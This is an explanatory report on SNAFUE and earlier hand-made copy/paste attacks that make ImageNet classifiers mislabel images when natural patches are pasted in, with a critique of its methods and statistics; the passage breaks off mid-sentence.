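# Automated search for natural-feature weaknesses in image classifiers

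## What is a natural-feature weakness, and how were the first ones found?

A natural-feature weakness is a tendency of an image classifier to err when an ordinary, recognisable visual feature is present. For example, *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks* (Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) describes a classifier that tends to label a photograph of an envelope as a carton when a small picture of a cat is pasted into it. A person looking at the same image sees an envelope and a cat. The researchers' program, SNAFUE (Search for Natural Adversarial Features Using Embeddings), found this combination by itself.

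### Scores, embeddings and the success rate

An image classifier takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. The classifier here is ResNet18, an 18-layer neural network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Its labels are the 1,000 classes in the standard version of ImageNet, including "envelope", "carton", "bee" and "wok". For every picture, ResNet18 gives each class a score between 0 and 1, with all the scores adding up to 1, and returns the class with the highest score. Researchers often call these scores "confidence", although a network can give a wrong class a score close to 1.

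Just before computing the class scores, the network reduces the picture to a much shorter list of numbers called its embedding. In ResNet18, the embedding has 512 entries, and each is the average response of one learned detector across the picture. The last layer computes each class score from a weighted sum of these entries, using no other information about the image. Two pictures that look quite different to a person can therefore get the same label if their embeddings are close.

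In the example, "envelope" is the source class (the image's true class) and "carton" is the target class (the wrong answer the search tries to produce). The two, in that order, form a class pair. A copy/paste attack inserts one natural image into another to make the classifier output the target class. The attack is class-universal if it works on source-class images in general, not just on one well-chosen photograph. Casper and colleagues tested for this by inserting each patch at random positions into 50 source-class images. Each patch was 100 by 100 pixels and each image was 256 by 256, so a patch covered about 15% of the image.

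They measured the effect with a success rate:

success rate = share of patched images classified as the target − share of unpatched images classified as the target

Suppose the classifier calls 2 of 50 envelopes cartons without the cat patch, and 27 of 50 with it. The success rate is 54% minus 4%, or 50%. The subtraction matters most for similar classes, which the network sometimes confuses even without a patch. It does not correct for errors the patch may cause just by covering the envelope. Counting only one particular wrong answer helps somewhat, since there is no obvious reason for the classifier to label a hidden envelope a carton, but it helps less when the source and target classes already look alike.

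The vocabulary of attack comes from computer security, as does the term "red-teaming", which means attacking a system on purpose to learn where it fails. In this report, it means deliberately searching for pictures that a trained classifier gets wrong, in order to understand or repair the classifier. The people searching usually have full access to the network's internal numbers, which an outside attacker might lack.

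### Noise, hard photographs and new combinations

Most early research on fooling classifiers concerned a different kind of failure. A program computes a very small change to the pixels of a photograph, and the classifier changes its answer even though the picture looks the same. When researchers amplify the change to make it visible, it usually resembles random or faintly textured noise. Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, object that a person can learn very little from such noise beyond the fact that the attack is possible. To illustrate this, they computed two patches, each meant to make a classifier mistake bees for flies. The patch they optimised pixel by pixel was a fine-grained pattern with no coherent object. The one they optimised through an image generator contained coloured circles, which a person can name and look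 for in the world.

Other failures occur on unaltered photographs. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues introduced ImageNet-A in *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2021), a test set of such photographs chosen because a trained classifier got them wrong. Unusual settings, distracting objects and partly hidden subjects often cause such errors. Casper, Nadeau and Kreiman give another example in *One Thing to Fool them All* (2022), an earlier version of the study with the bees. They gave a classifier a picture of a mimic octopus, which imitates a sea snake's banding but not its shape, and the classifier labelled it "sea snake" with a score of 0.57.

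The cat on the envelope belongs to neither group, because the error arises from the combination. Each half of the picture is ordinary, and the classifier may handle each well separately. If nobody has photographed that combination, ImageNet-A cannot reveal the error, because it contains only existing photographs.

The usual way to evaluate a classifier has the same gap. Researchers hold back a set of labelled photographs and count how many the network classifies correctly. ImageNet's validation set holds 50,000 images, 50 for each class. If none of the 50 envelopes lies next to a cat, the weakness has no effect on measured accuracy. If one does, and the network classifies it as a carton, accuracy drops by two thousandths of a percentage point. Accuracy is an average over the kinds of picture that were collected, so even a high figure is weak evidence of how the network handles rare combinations.

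Rare combinations matter where people want to evade the classifier, because they can produce such combinations deliberately. Casper, Nadeau and colleagues point to a precedent in which people inserted other images into pornographic pictures to get them past automatic content filters.

Natural patches are also needed when a computed patch looks like something nameable. A computed patch with coloured circles may fool the network because of the circles or because of a faint pattern that the optimisation added among them, and we can't tell which by looking. A photograph of a traffic light has coloured circles but no such added pattern. If adding the photograph to images of bees also makes the network classify them as flies, this supports the explanation that the circles fool the network.

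### Nine attacks made by hand

Jesse Mu and Jacob Andreas used the term "copy-paste" adversarial examples in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (2020) to distinguish them from imperceptible noise. They studied scene classifiers, using the Places365 dataset. When they recoloured the water in a picture of a swimming hole blue, several networks classified the picture as a grotto. When Casper and colleagues built SNAFUE, they knew of nine successful copy/paste attacks on ImageNet classifiers, three from each of three earlier works, and they used all nine as a first test of the automated search. In each of the earlier works, a tool displayed something about the inside of a network, and a person had to work out what to paste.

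The oldest three come from Carter, Armstrong, Schubert and colleagues, in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019). An activation atlas is a map of what a network responds to. To make one, the researchers ran a million ImageNet photographs through InceptionV1, a classifier from 2014, and recorded the activity of one layer at one random spot in each picture. They arranged the records on a plane with similar ones close together, laid a grid over the plane and averaged the records in each cell. An optimisation program then drew an image for each cell that would produce the cell's average activity. The result is a sheet of small icons, each marked with the class it most supports. To compare two classes, the researchers placed icons that favoured one class on the left and icons that favoured the other on the right.

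In the comparison of "grey whale" with "great white shark", the researchers interpreted one icon on the shark side as a detector for a shark's white teeth and pink inner mouth that also responded to the red stitching on a baseball. They were guessing from a blurry, computer-generated picture, but the class labels helped, because the same detector also supported various kinds of ball. They tested the guess by adding a baseball to a photograph of a grey whale. A small baseball changed the classifier's answer to "great white shark", but a larger one changed it to "baseball", so the size of the patch also had to be adjusted.

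The other two attacks came about in the same way. A patch showing something round, shiny and metallic, which the network associated with steam locomotives, moved its classification of snorkellers towards "scuba diver", apparently because the network used the same detectors for air tanks. A patch of noodles moved its classification of frying pans towards "wok". OpenAI's *Introducing Activation Atlases* explains that the network distinguished the two pans partly by a sensible cue, the wok's rounder and deeper shape, and partly by the food around them. The noodles lowered the original class's score less than the patches in the other two cases did.

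For each attack, Carter and colleagues tried ten patches on 1,000 training images of the source class, and the label changed to the target in about two images out of five. When they chose the best of four corners and the most effective patch size for each image, the share rose to about one in two. They also tested patches of random noise to make sure that the effect did not come from covering up the original object. The results are solid evidence that the weaknesses extended beyond a few photographs, at least in the one network they tested.

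In *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022), Hernandez, Schwettmann, Bau and colleagues present a system that writes a short description of a single neuron, one of the detectors inside a network. The system collects the 15 images that activate the neuron most, marks the regions responsible, and looks for a phrase that people would be likely to use for those regions and less likely to use for neurons in general. The researchers then searched a ResNet18 for neurons whose descriptions contained very dissimilar words, because they suspected that a detector for two unrelated things would cause the network to make errors.

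One such neuron had a description that mentioned both animals and vehicles. It fed directly into the output layer, and its connection weights showed that it strongly influenced the classes "amphibian", "hermit crab" and "jeep". The researchers picked three validation photographs that contained neither animals nor vehicles, then pasted in the central object from other photographs that contained one or the other. When they pasted in a military vehicle, the network classified the picture as "amphibian". Software had written the neuron's description, but people chose the neuron, the photographs and the object to cut out.

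Hernandez and colleagues seem to have misinterpreted the class "amphibian". They treat it as an animal class with no relation to the pasted object, but its full name in ImageNet's list is "amphibian, amphibious vehicle", and frogs and salamanders have classes of their own. Classifying a military vehicle as another kind of vehicle is a much less surprising mistake. The attack still counts among the nine, but it is weak evidence that the neuron confuses vehicles with animals. None of the three attacks in this group was class-universal, since the researchers developed each for a single source image.

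The last three attacks used a different method, which starts from a chosen class pair. Casper, Nadeau and colleagues picked a source and a target, used an image generator to compute synthetic patches that pushed source images towards the target, and then inspected the patches by eye for anything that resembled a real object. For bees and flies, the coloured circles in the patches looked like a traffic light, so they pasted photographs of traffic lights into photographs of bees and checked the network's scores. In one case the network went from 55% for "bee" to 97% for "fly". The procedure still involved trial and error, but they limited themselves to ten natural patches for each successful attack.

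The earlier version of the study labels its guesses with question marks ("Traffic Light?", "Blue Coloration?", "Butterfly Wings?") and gives the average score of the target class before and after the insertion:

| Source class → target class | Pasted feature | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bee → fly | Traffic light | 0.30 | 0.87 |
| Indian elephant → African elephant | Blue object | 0.44 | 0.73 |
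| Pufferfish → lionfish | Butterfly wings | 0.02 | 0.46 |

These averages cover only the six images, out of 50, on which each attack worked best, so they show that the attacks can succeed but not how often. In two of the rows, the network already gave the target a substantial score before anyone pasted anything, which fits the researchers' remark that the method works most clearly when the two classes are related. The figures also cannot be compared with the two-in-five rate from Carter and colleagues, who counted changed labels over 1,000 images, or with results from attacks that were each built for one photograph. The success rate introduced with SNAFUE put all nine attacks on the same scale.

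A fourth attempt in the same study tried to make the classifier mistake traffic lights for flies. The synthetic patches differed from those for bees, which supported the researchers' view that a useful feature depends on the source class as well as the target. The natural patches did not produce the targeted error. The researchers did not keep to ten patches in this case, and they did not claim that the resulting pictures were true attacks.

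### Why handwork does not scale

A classifier with 1,000 classes has 999,000 possible pairs of source and target class. The nine attacks cover at most nine of them. If a person needed one hour to inspect the patches or icons for a pair, find suitable photographs and test them, covering every pair would take about 500 years of normal working time. An hour is probably too little, because a person could try any number of objects, sizes and positions for each pair.

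More staff would not remove the difficulty, because people find the features they are ready to recognise. Casper, Nadeau and colleagues tried a method similar to the activation atlas on their own class pairs, generating images that typified each class. They saw little in the fly images that resembled a traffic light and no extra blue in the African elephant images, so someone relying on those images would have had no reason to try either patch. Readers also cannot tell from the nine published successes how common such weaknesses are, because the three works do not report how many comparisons failed. Carter and colleagues acknowledged that some of their comparisons yielded no usable patch, and expected that a systematic search would need a different approach.

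## How can a program find natural patches that fool a classifier?

The simplest program would paste every available photograph into every test image of the source class and record the classifier's output. SNAFUE chooses from a pool of 265,457 pictures, so with 50 source images this would take more than 13 million insertions for one class pair, and the program would have to start again for the next pair. Researchers usually speed up such searches by computing how the target class's score changes with each pixel, then changing all the pixels slightly in the direction that raises it. This does not work with a fixed pool of photographs, because moving a picture of a cat partway towards one of a traffic light gives a blend that is not in the pool.

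SNAFUE therefore first uses calculus to compute artificial patches that fool the classifier. It then searches the pool for photographs whose embeddings in the same classifier are similar to those of the artificial patches, and pastes only the most similar ones into test images. Casper and colleagues ran this search on ResNet18, the network that misclassified the envelope with the cat as a carton.

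### Computing the synthetic patches

The artificial patches come from a method that Casper, Nadeau and colleagues developed for their study of bees and traffic lights. They called these patches robust feature-level adversaries. "Feature-level" means a patch contains shapes and colours that a person can describe. "Robust" means it works on many source images, in many positions and under varied viewing conditions. The researchers took the idea from animals such as the ringlet butterfly, whose wings have eye-like spots that startle predators. The spots work on different predators and against different backgrounds, and people can easily describe them.

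To get shapes instead of noise, the researchers used BigGAN, an image generator from 2018. BigGAN passes a list of random numbers and a class label through a series of layers to produce a picture. The numbers inside these layers are its latent activations. Changing one pixel of a finished picture affects only that pixel, but changing the latent activations can alter the colour, outline or texture of a whole area. The later layers then render the change in the style of the photographs BigGAN learned from.

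The program leaves the generator's own weights alone and adjusts a perturbation, δ, which it adds to the activations of one layer. For SNAFUE, the researchers also let the program adjust the generator's inputs, because this gave better patches. The program looks for the δ that minimises the average of the following sum:

L(C(A(x, δ, t, l)), y) + R(A(x, δ, t, l))

Here x is a source image, t a random transformation of the patch and l a random position. A produces the patch, transforms it and pastes it into the image. C is the classifier under attack and y is the target class. L is the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the classifier's score for the target class. L is about 4.6 when that score is 0.01 and about 0.7 when it is 0.5. R is a penalty on the patch's appearance.

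At each step, the program draws 32 combinations of image, transformation and position, computes how the sum changes with each number in δ, and adjusts δ to lower the sum. SNAFUE takes 64 of these steps, so it uses 2,048 insertions to make each synthetic patch.

Averaging over x, t and l makes the patch robust. The program cannot choose the photograph or the position, so a patch that works only on one envelope, or only in the top left corner, scores poorly. In the 2021 study, the transformations were random colour changes, blur, noise, rotation and perspective shifts. SNAFUE also randomly resizes the patch. Blur and noise tend to destroy fine patterns that depend on exact pixel values, which favours larger shapes. The choice of x also ties the patch to a source class, which is why the researchers got different patches for bees than for traffic lights.

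The full penalty has four terms:

R(a) = λ₁ · TV(a) + λ₂ · (discriminator's loss) + λ₃ · H(C′(P(a))) − λ₄ · L(C′(P(a)), y)

In this formula, a is the patched image, P(a) is the patch cut out of it and enlarged, and the λs set the weight of each term. TV, or total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so it discourages fine noise. The discriminator is the network trained to tell BigGAN's pictures from photographs, and its term rewards patches that pass for photographs. C′ is an auxiliary classifier applied to the patch alone. H is the entropy of its scores, which is low when one class gets nearly all of the total, so the third term rewards patches that clearly resemble one kind of thing. The last term has a minus sign, so it rewards patches that C′ scores as unlike the target.

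Casper, Nadeau and colleagues used versions of ResNet50, a deeper version of ResNet18, as the auxiliary classifier. Other researchers had trained these networks on images altered to fool them. Such training makes a network less sensitive to faint patterns, and the resulting patches were easier to interpret.

SNAFUE drops the discriminator and the entropy term but keeps the penalty for resembling the target. Without the penalty, the program could make an envelope pass for a carton by drawing a carton on it, which would reveal no weakness. The researchers used none of these three terms when they made their copy/paste attacks by hand. A person who sees something fly-like in a patch can ignore it and look for another feature, but an automatic search compares whole embeddings, so it needs another way to avoid patches that simply depict the target.

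For each class pair, SNAFUE computes 30 synthetic patches and keeps the ten that fool the classifier best. The extra patches help because the optimisation does not always succeed. In the instructions published with their code, Casper, Nadeau and colleagues warn that the attacks "can have variable success" and advise running several trials each time.

### How strong the synthetic patches are

A search that starts from synthetic patches depends on their quality. Casper, Nadeau and colleagues tested such patches on a ResNet50 in 2021. Their conditions were harder than SNAFUE requires, because each patch had to work on images of any class and the program picked the target class at random. They compared seven versions of the method, from the full one down to plain pixel optimisation. With each version, they generated patches until they had 250 that the classifier did not label as the target class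 when shown alone. The patches from plain pixel optimisation had the weakest effect on the classifier.

The researchers also pasted in ordinary photographs of the target class, shrunk to the size of a patch. These gave the target class an average score of only 0.0024. A small photograph of the target is therefore a poor way to make the classifier choose that class when the source image can be anything, and a computed patch can do much better.

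They then printed ten patches, the best of 100 new ones, and photographed each beside nine objects, including a banana, a backpack and a toaster. The classifier had recognised every object without a patch. With a patch, the target's average score was 0.312, more than half of what the same patches achieved on a computer. The standard deviation over the 90 photographs was 0.318, about as large as the average, so the effect varied widely between photographs. The experiment still shows that the patches do not depend on exact pixel values, which printing and photography would have changed.

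In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the generator itself instead of perturbing its activations separately for each patch. The altered generator can quickly produce any number of patches for inspection, and these looked different from those made by the original method. SNAFUE uses the original method in its simplest form. In the 2021 study, the researchers also changed a region inside a generated picture or cut an irregular shape out of one, but square patches generally worked best.

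### Comparing photographs with the synthetic patches

The pool of natural pictures needs no labels. Casper and colleagues list 50,000 images from ImageNet's validation set, 100,000 from TinyImageNet (small pictures from 200 ImageNet classes), 57,500 from OpenSurfaces (a catalogue of materials and surfaces) and 37,953 other images from Broden, which has labels for objects, parts and textures. Four more images came from a separate test with planted flaws. These add up to 245,457, but the paper gives a total of 265,457. TinyImageNet's validation and test sets together hold 20,000 images, so the total may include them.

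SNAFUE can only find features that appear in at least one picture in the pool. The candidates can be images other than photographs. Someone interested in road signs, for instance, could fill the pool with thousands of computer-drawn variants.

The program passes every picture in the pool through ResNet18 as a complete image, without pasting it into another. It stores the 512-number embeddings in a table, U, with one row per picture. It does the same for the ten synthetic patches to produce a second table, V, with ten rows. The program computes V for each class pair but U only once, because U depends only on the classifier and the pool. The embeddings come from a late layer, which Casper, Li and colleagues report worked better than the alternatives they tried.

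To compare a natural embedding u with a synthetic embedding v, the program uses cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The numerator is the sum of the products of matching entries, and the denominator is the product of the two embeddings' lengths. The result is 1 when the embeddings have the same proportions and 0 when no entry is nonzero in both. It cannot be negative, because ResNet18 sets negative responses to zero before it averages them. The program compares each photograph with all ten synthetic patches and ranks it by its highest similarity, so a photograph can reach the top by resembling only one of them.

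The structure of ResNet18 suggests that similar embeddings will have similar effects. Each entry in an embedding is an average over the whole picture, so pasting a patch over 15% of an envelope photograph gives an embedding that is very roughly 85% the envelope's and 15% the patch's. The class scores depend on weighted sums of these entries, so a photograph whose embedding is proportional to a synthetic patch's should push the sums in the same direction.

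This is only an approximation, for two reasons. First, cosine similarity ignores magnitude. Embeddings of (2, 1, 0) and (4, 2, 0) have a similarity of 1, although the second pushes the scores twice as far. Second, the network may respond differently to a picture once it is small. Casper, Nadeau and colleagues describe a synthetic patch with "pufferfish" as its target that clearly showed a crane, and the network classified it as a crane at full size. The patch also had some of a pufferfish's colouring and pattern, which the researchers suggest became more prominent when the patch shrank and the finer details of the crane faded. An embedding computed at full size would not reflect this change.

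### Weighting the embeddings

Before comparing the two tables, SNAFUE adjusts V with two sets of weights. The first set reduces the influence of detectors that respond to some of the synthetic patches and not to others. For each of the 512 entries, the program takes the ten values in that column of V and computes their mean, μ_j, and their standard deviation, s_j. Then:

cv_j = s_j / (μ_j + ε)

w_j = 1 − cv_j if cv_j is at most 1, and 0 otherwise

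The ratio cv_j is the coefficient of variation, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If all ten patches activate a detector equally, cv_j is 0 and the entry keeps its full value. If the standard deviation of the values exceeds their mean, the entry drops out.

A small example shows how this can change the ranking. Suppose embeddings have three entries instead of 512, and two synthetic patches have embeddings (2, 1, 0) and (2, 1, 2). The embeddings agree on the first two entries, so each of those entries gets a weight of 1. In the last entry, the values are 0 and 2, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of about 1.41. The ratio of standard deviation to mean exceeds 1, so the weight is 0. Thus w = (1, 1, 0), and both synthetic embeddings become (2, 1, 0).

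The pool contains two photographs, A with the embedding (2, 1, 2) and B with (1, 2, 0):

| Photograph | Similarity to (2, 1, 0) | Similarity to (2, 1, 2) | Score before weighting | Score after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = (2, 1, 2) | 0.745 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.745 |
| B = (1, 2, 0) | 0.800 | 0.596 | 0.800 | 0.800 |

Before weighting, A ranks first because it matches one synthetic patch exactly. After weighting, B ranks first. Part of A's match was in the last entry, which is probably not essential to the attack because the other synthetic patch worked without it.

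The order changes only because SNAFUE applies w to the synthetic embeddings but not the natural ones. If it applied w to both, A would become (2, 1, 0) and score 1.0 again. As it is, the last entry of A adds nothing to the numerator of the cosine but still adds to A's length in the denominator. The weighting therefore favours photographs that contain the shared feature and little else. This is reasonable because other content could push the classifier towards another class, but the search may miss some good candidates, such as a photograph with a cat in front of a busy background.

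The same formula makes it harder to find two different weaknesses at once. Suppose five of the ten synthetic patches fool the classifier with stripes and the other five with circles, and each group leaves the other group's detectors at zero. Each of these detectors then has a coefficient of variation of 1.05, so both features get a weight of 0 and the search continues without them. If a detector responds equally to six patches and not at all to the other four, its weight is still only 0.14. Real activations are less tidy, but w is clearly higher for a feature that most of the synthetic patches share than for one that appears in half of them.

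The second set of weights is meant to give more influence to the synthetic patches that fool the classifier best. Let g_i be the average increase in the target's score when the program pastes in synthetic patch i, with any negative value replaced by zero. Then:

h_i = (g_i − g_min) / (g_max − g_min)

The program gives the strongest of the ten synthetic patches a weight of 1 and the weakest a weight of 0, then multiplies every entry in row i of V by the weight h_i. However, cosine similarity ignores the length of an embedding. Multiplying a whole row by 0.2 makes both the numerator and the denominator five times smaller, so the similarity stays the same. A synthetic patch with a weight of 0.2 therefore influences the ranking exactly as much as one with a weight of 1.

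The exception is a weight of 0, which turns the whole row into zeros. The cosine is then zero divided by zero, and software that guards against this usually returns 0, so the patch can no longer help select any photographs. The weakest of the ten synthetic patches always gets this weight, so the ranking uses at most nine. In the example with two patches, one would drop out, but the scores would not change because w has already made the two rows identical.

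This follows from the formulas as Casper and colleagues printed them. A program would give h_i its full effect if it used the numerator without dividing by the lengths, or if it multiplied each similarity by h_i after computing the cosine. The second option seems closer to what the researchers wanted. The flaw is probably not serious, because the ten patches are already the best of 30. But it means the ranking contains less information about effectiveness than the description of the method suggests.

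### From 300 candidates to ten

The program goes down the ranking and takes the 300 most similar photographs, skipping any for which the target is among the classifier's ten highest-scoring classes. This filter serves the same purpose as the penalty on the synthetic patches. If the target is "carton", a photograph that already has "carton" among its ten highest-scoring classes does not count as a surprising cause of the error.

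The filter relies on the predictions of the classifier being tested, so it can let through pictures that a person would reject. In a search for patches that would make the classifier label a hippopotamus as an Indian elephant, SNAFUE selected photographs of African elephants. These passed the filter because "Indian elephant" was not among the classifier's ten most likely classes for them, although they obviously resemble the target. A person reviewing the results has to discard such cases.

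The program enlarges each of the 300 photographs from 64 by 64 to 100 by 100 pixels and tests it at random positions on the 50 source-class images. A 64 by 64 patch would cover one sixteenth of a source image, the limit used in the 2021 study. The enlarged patches cover more than twice that area, which should make the attacks easier. The program then keeps the ten photographs that raise the target's average score the most. Testing the photographs adds little to the running time, most of which is spent computing the synthetic patches.

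In this step, SNAFUE ranks the photographs by the target's score, whereas the published success rates are based on changed labels. These two measures can rank patches differently. Suppose one patch raises the target's score by 0.35 on every image, but the source class always stays ahead. Another raises it by 0.9 on 15 of the 50 images, changing the label each time, and has no effect on the rest. The first patch has the higher average increase (0.35 against 0.27), but its success rate is 0%, and the second's is 30%. A search that ranked by changed labels might therefore return more successful patches from the same 300.

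The search uses the same 50 images to select patches and to measure their success rates, and the validation set has no other images of that class for an independent test. Reusing the images makes the reported rates somewhat too high. If each of 300 patches had a 10% chance of fooling the classifier on any given image, the ten luckiest would fool it on about 20% of the 50 images. The exaggeration is smaller if some patches are truly better than others, as they surely are here, but a new set of source images would give a fairer estimate.

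Random positions have the opposite effect, because they include places where a patch has little influence. Carter and colleagues, who made the baseball and noodle attacks by hand, got a higher rate when they chose the best corner and size for each image. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* (2025) maps the effect of position in more detail with PatchMap, a benchmark made by pasting ten computed patches into all 50,000 validation images, at three sizes and at every second pixel position. According to the paper, earlier studies had mostly used fixed positions, such as the centre or a corner, or had varied the position on only a handful of images. SNAFUE's success rates are for a patch in a typical position, and someone who could choose the position would probably get a higher rate.

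### What the natural patches add

The synthetic patches generally fool the classifier more reliably than the photographs do. The photographs are useful because, like the traffic light in the test with the bees, they contain no pattern that an optimisation added to fool the network. Blur, noise and the total variation term discourage such hidden patterns in a synthetic patch but do not rule them out, as the crane with the pufferfish colouring shows.

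The argument is weaker for any single photograph. SNAFUE picks ten photographs from a quarter of a million, and in a pool that large a few may fool the network because of incidental texture or lighting. Ten photographs that all show cats are better evidence, because the same coincidence is unlikely to occur in all of them. But the program chose all ten for their resemblance to the same synthetic patches, so they may also share some less obvious property. A stricter test would paste in cat photographs that the program had not selected and compare their effect with that of photographs that have similar colour and texture but no cat.

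Natural patches also bring the test closer to how a classifier might be used. A person can recognize the cat in a patch, photograph real cats next to real envelopes and check how the network classifies the photos. This check is still necessary because a pasted square may have visible edges, and its lighting and scale rarely match the surroundings. When Casper, Li and colleagues later trained a network to respond to planted patches, they blurred the borders so that it would not just learn to react to sharp edges. In SNAFUE's tests, all 300 candidates are squares of the same size, so edges alone cannot explain why some photographs fool the network and others fail. The edges could still contribute to the effect of the successful patches.

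Sometimes the ten photographs do not suggest any explanation. When Casper and colleagues searched for patches that make a network mistake damselflies for dragonflies, the selected pictures had no obvious visual feature in common. In another search, for patches that make it mistake a redbone for a vizsla, another reddish-brown breed of dog, the pictures had too many features in common. Several contained brown animals, eyes, noses, blue backgrounds or green grass, and the researchers could not tell by looking which of these mattered to the network.

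## What did the search across ImageNet find?

Casper and colleagues tested SNAFUE on three sets of class pairs. It found successful patches for all nine pairs for which people had already made attacks by hand. It also found a patch that worked on at least half of the source images for about one in five of 5,000 pairs of classes that ResNet18 tends to confuse, but for only one of 100 pairs that combine an item of clothing with something found in traffic.

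### Repeating the nine handmade attacks

Casper, Li and colleagues describe the first test in their 2023 follow-up. For each of nine attacks, the program received the source class and the target class, such as "grey whale" and "great white shark", and returned ten natural patches. Six of the attacks had to work on source-class images in general. Hernandez and colleagues had developed the other three for one photograph each, so the program used the same photographs for those.

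SNAFUE found successful patches in all nine cases. They usually contained features similar to those people had found, and some contained features that nobody had reported. The researchers judged the similarity themselves and set no minimum success rate for counting a patch as successful. Six of the original attacks were on other networks (InceptionV1 and ResNet50), so finding them again in ResNet18 suggests that these weaknesses are not specific to one network.

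The test was easier because people had picked the pairs and knew that each had a weakness. The pool was also likely to contain the right objects, since it has at least 50 photographs each of baseballs, traffic lights and carbonara. The program tried 300 pictures for each pair, far more than a person would. The result shows that a program can take over guessing what to paste once someone has chosen a promising pair.

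### Choosing 5,000 pairs

Casper and colleagues chose pairs automatically using a confusion matrix, a table with one row for each true class and one column for each class the network can output. Each entry C_ij is the mean score that ResNet18 gives class j over the 50 validation images of class i, rather than the usual count of predicted labels.

To fill the row for "envelope", the program runs the 50 envelope photographs through the network and averages their scores for each of the 1,000 classes. It then takes the five classes with the highest averages, other than "envelope" itself, as targets. Doing this for every class gives 5,000 pairs, about half a percent of all possible pairs. Average scores are more useful than error counts because, with only 50 photographs, many wrong classes would tie at zero or one error.

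This rule favours success. The researchers chose it because earlier copy/paste attacks had been much easier between related classes, and the way a network computes its scores helps explain why. To turn the weighted sum z for each class into a score, ResNet18 raises e to the power of each sum and divides by the total. The ratio of two scores therefore depends only on the difference between their sums:

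target's score / source's score = e^(z_target − z_source)

Suppose the network gives an envelope photograph a score of 0.60 for "envelope" and 0.05 for "carton". The envelope score is 12 times the carton score, so the sum for "carton" is lower by the natural logarithm of 12, or about 2.5. For a class with a score of 0.0001, the ratio is 6,000 and the gap is 8.7. A patch has to close the gap to change the label, so it must push the network about three and a half times as far towards that class as towards "carton".

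Some confusions between similar classes matter more than others. Few people would mind if a classifier called a photocopier a printer, but Casper, Li and colleagues point out that a self-driving car must distinguish a red traffic light from a yellow one.

### How often the patches worked

The 5,000 searches returned 50,000 natural patches. Of these, 3,451 (6.9%) had a success rate of at least 50%, meaning that each raised the number of images the network classified as the target by at least 25 out of 50. The synthetic patches that guided the search generally had much higher success rates.

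For 963 of the 5,000 pairs, the best of the ten natural patches worked on at least half of the images. Casper and colleagues report this share as 19.5%, but 963 out of 5,000 is 19.3%.

The successful patches were concentrated in a minority of pairs. All 3,451 successful patches, those that reached 50%, belong to the 963 pairs, an average of 3.6 per pair. If the successes had been spread randomly among the 50,000 patches, about half of the pairs would have had at least one. One likely reason is that the ten patches for a pair often show similar things and so succeed or fail together. Another is that the network may separate some pairs so poorly that many different patches can change the label.

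In many of the successful sets, the patches have something in common that a person can name. Besides the cats that turn envelopes into cartons, the researchers report these associations:

- Cats also make the network classify photocopiers as printers.
- Young children make it classify a bicycle built for two as a tricycle.
- Black and white birds push it towards "killer whale".
- Parallel lines push it towards "spatula".
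- Red and orange cars push it towards "fiddler crab".

Some of these associations make sense in hindsight, since killer whales are black and white and small children ride tricycles. Casper, Li and colleagues suspect that some come from the training photographs and others from the way the network represents images.

Casper and colleagues refer to "hundreds of easily-describable sets of vulnerabilities" in the summary of their 2022 paper. The 963 pairs make "hundreds" plausible as a count of successful attacks. It is less certain how many are easy to describe, because the researchers did not report a count or ask other people to describe the sets. They also acknowledge they picked their favourite examples for publication.

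### Comparison with pieces of the target

To provide a comparison for the 6.9% share, Casper and colleagues made control patches by cutting pieces from the centre of target-class photographs. They tested these in the same way and kept the same proportion of candidates, which for SNAFUE is ten out of 300. The share for the control patches was 10.4%. In *Adversarial Patch* (2017), Tom Brown and colleagues made a similar comparison, using a picture of a toaster as the control for their computed patches.

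The control patches have an advantage because they show at least part of the target. If someone pastes a piece of a carton onto an envelope, the picture contains both, and "carton" is arguably a correct answer. SNAFUE's filter removes most pictures that show the target, but its patches still reached the 50% mark about two-thirds as often as the control patches. Other features, such as cats and parallel lines, can evidently have nearly as much effect as the target itself.

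However, cutting up photographs of the target, which requires no search, worked better than SNAFUE for making the network output that target. SNAFUE is more useful for finding associations that people don't expect.

An earlier experiment suggests that the test conditions explain part of SNAFUE's success. In 2021, Casper, Nadeau and colleagues had also pasted in pieces from the centre of target-class photographs, but they used source images of any class and chose the targets at random. The target's average score was only 0.0018, hardly more than the 0.001 that an equal split among 1,000 classes would give. In the 2022 experiment, one in ten such patches changed the label of at least half of the images. That experiment used targets that the network already confused with the source, patches more than twice as large, and only the best one in 30 candidates. These conditions also helped SNAFUE's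 patches, so the 6.9% does not measure the contribution of the search alone.

### The missing control with random pictures

Measuring how much the comparison of embeddings contributed would require a control with random pictures that do not show the target. The program would draw 300 pictures from the pool, apply the same filter, test them on the same 50 images and keep the best ten. If only 1% of those patches reached a success rate of 50%, the comparison of embeddings would explain most of the success, whereas a figure of 6% would mean that most of it came from trying 300 pictures on an easy pair. Casper and colleagues report no such control in the 2022 paper or in 2023, when they repeat the results.

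The researchers varied the size of the search, using 100 randomly chosen class pairs and averaging the results of the ten best attacks. Testing more natural candidates led to better final patches, but any number of synthetic patches from 4 to 64 worked about equally well. The researchers think this is because the synthetic patches for a pair resemble one another, which would also mean that the search can miss other weaknesses of the same pair. This explanation is reasonable if four synthetic patches already contain all the useful information. But the same result could also occur if the synthetic patches contributed little and the search succeeded mostly by testing candidates.

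Other researchers have used stricter controls, such as the random noise patches of Carter and colleagues. *Patch Shortcuts* (2021) describes a search for natural patches that change a classifier's answer from "no car" to "car". The researchers compared the selected patches with random ones, and also with altered versions of the selected patches. They shuffled the pixels or replaced them with their average colour, which removed the content but left a pasted square. The altered patches succeeded far less often, even compared with the random patches. The researchers attribute the few remaining successes to the edges of the squares and other side effects of pasting. These side effects were minor in their experiment, but SNAFUE's patches cover 15% of the image, and nobody has published the same check for them.

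### Did the search succeed on nearly every pair?

Casper and colleagues also report that in all but one of the 5,000 pairs, at least one natural patch fooled the classifier on at least one source image. This is a very low standard for a weakness, because each pair had ten patches and 50 source images, which gave 500 chances for a patch to succeed.

Suppose each insertion had only a 1% chance of producing the target label, independently of the others. The chance of at least one success would be:

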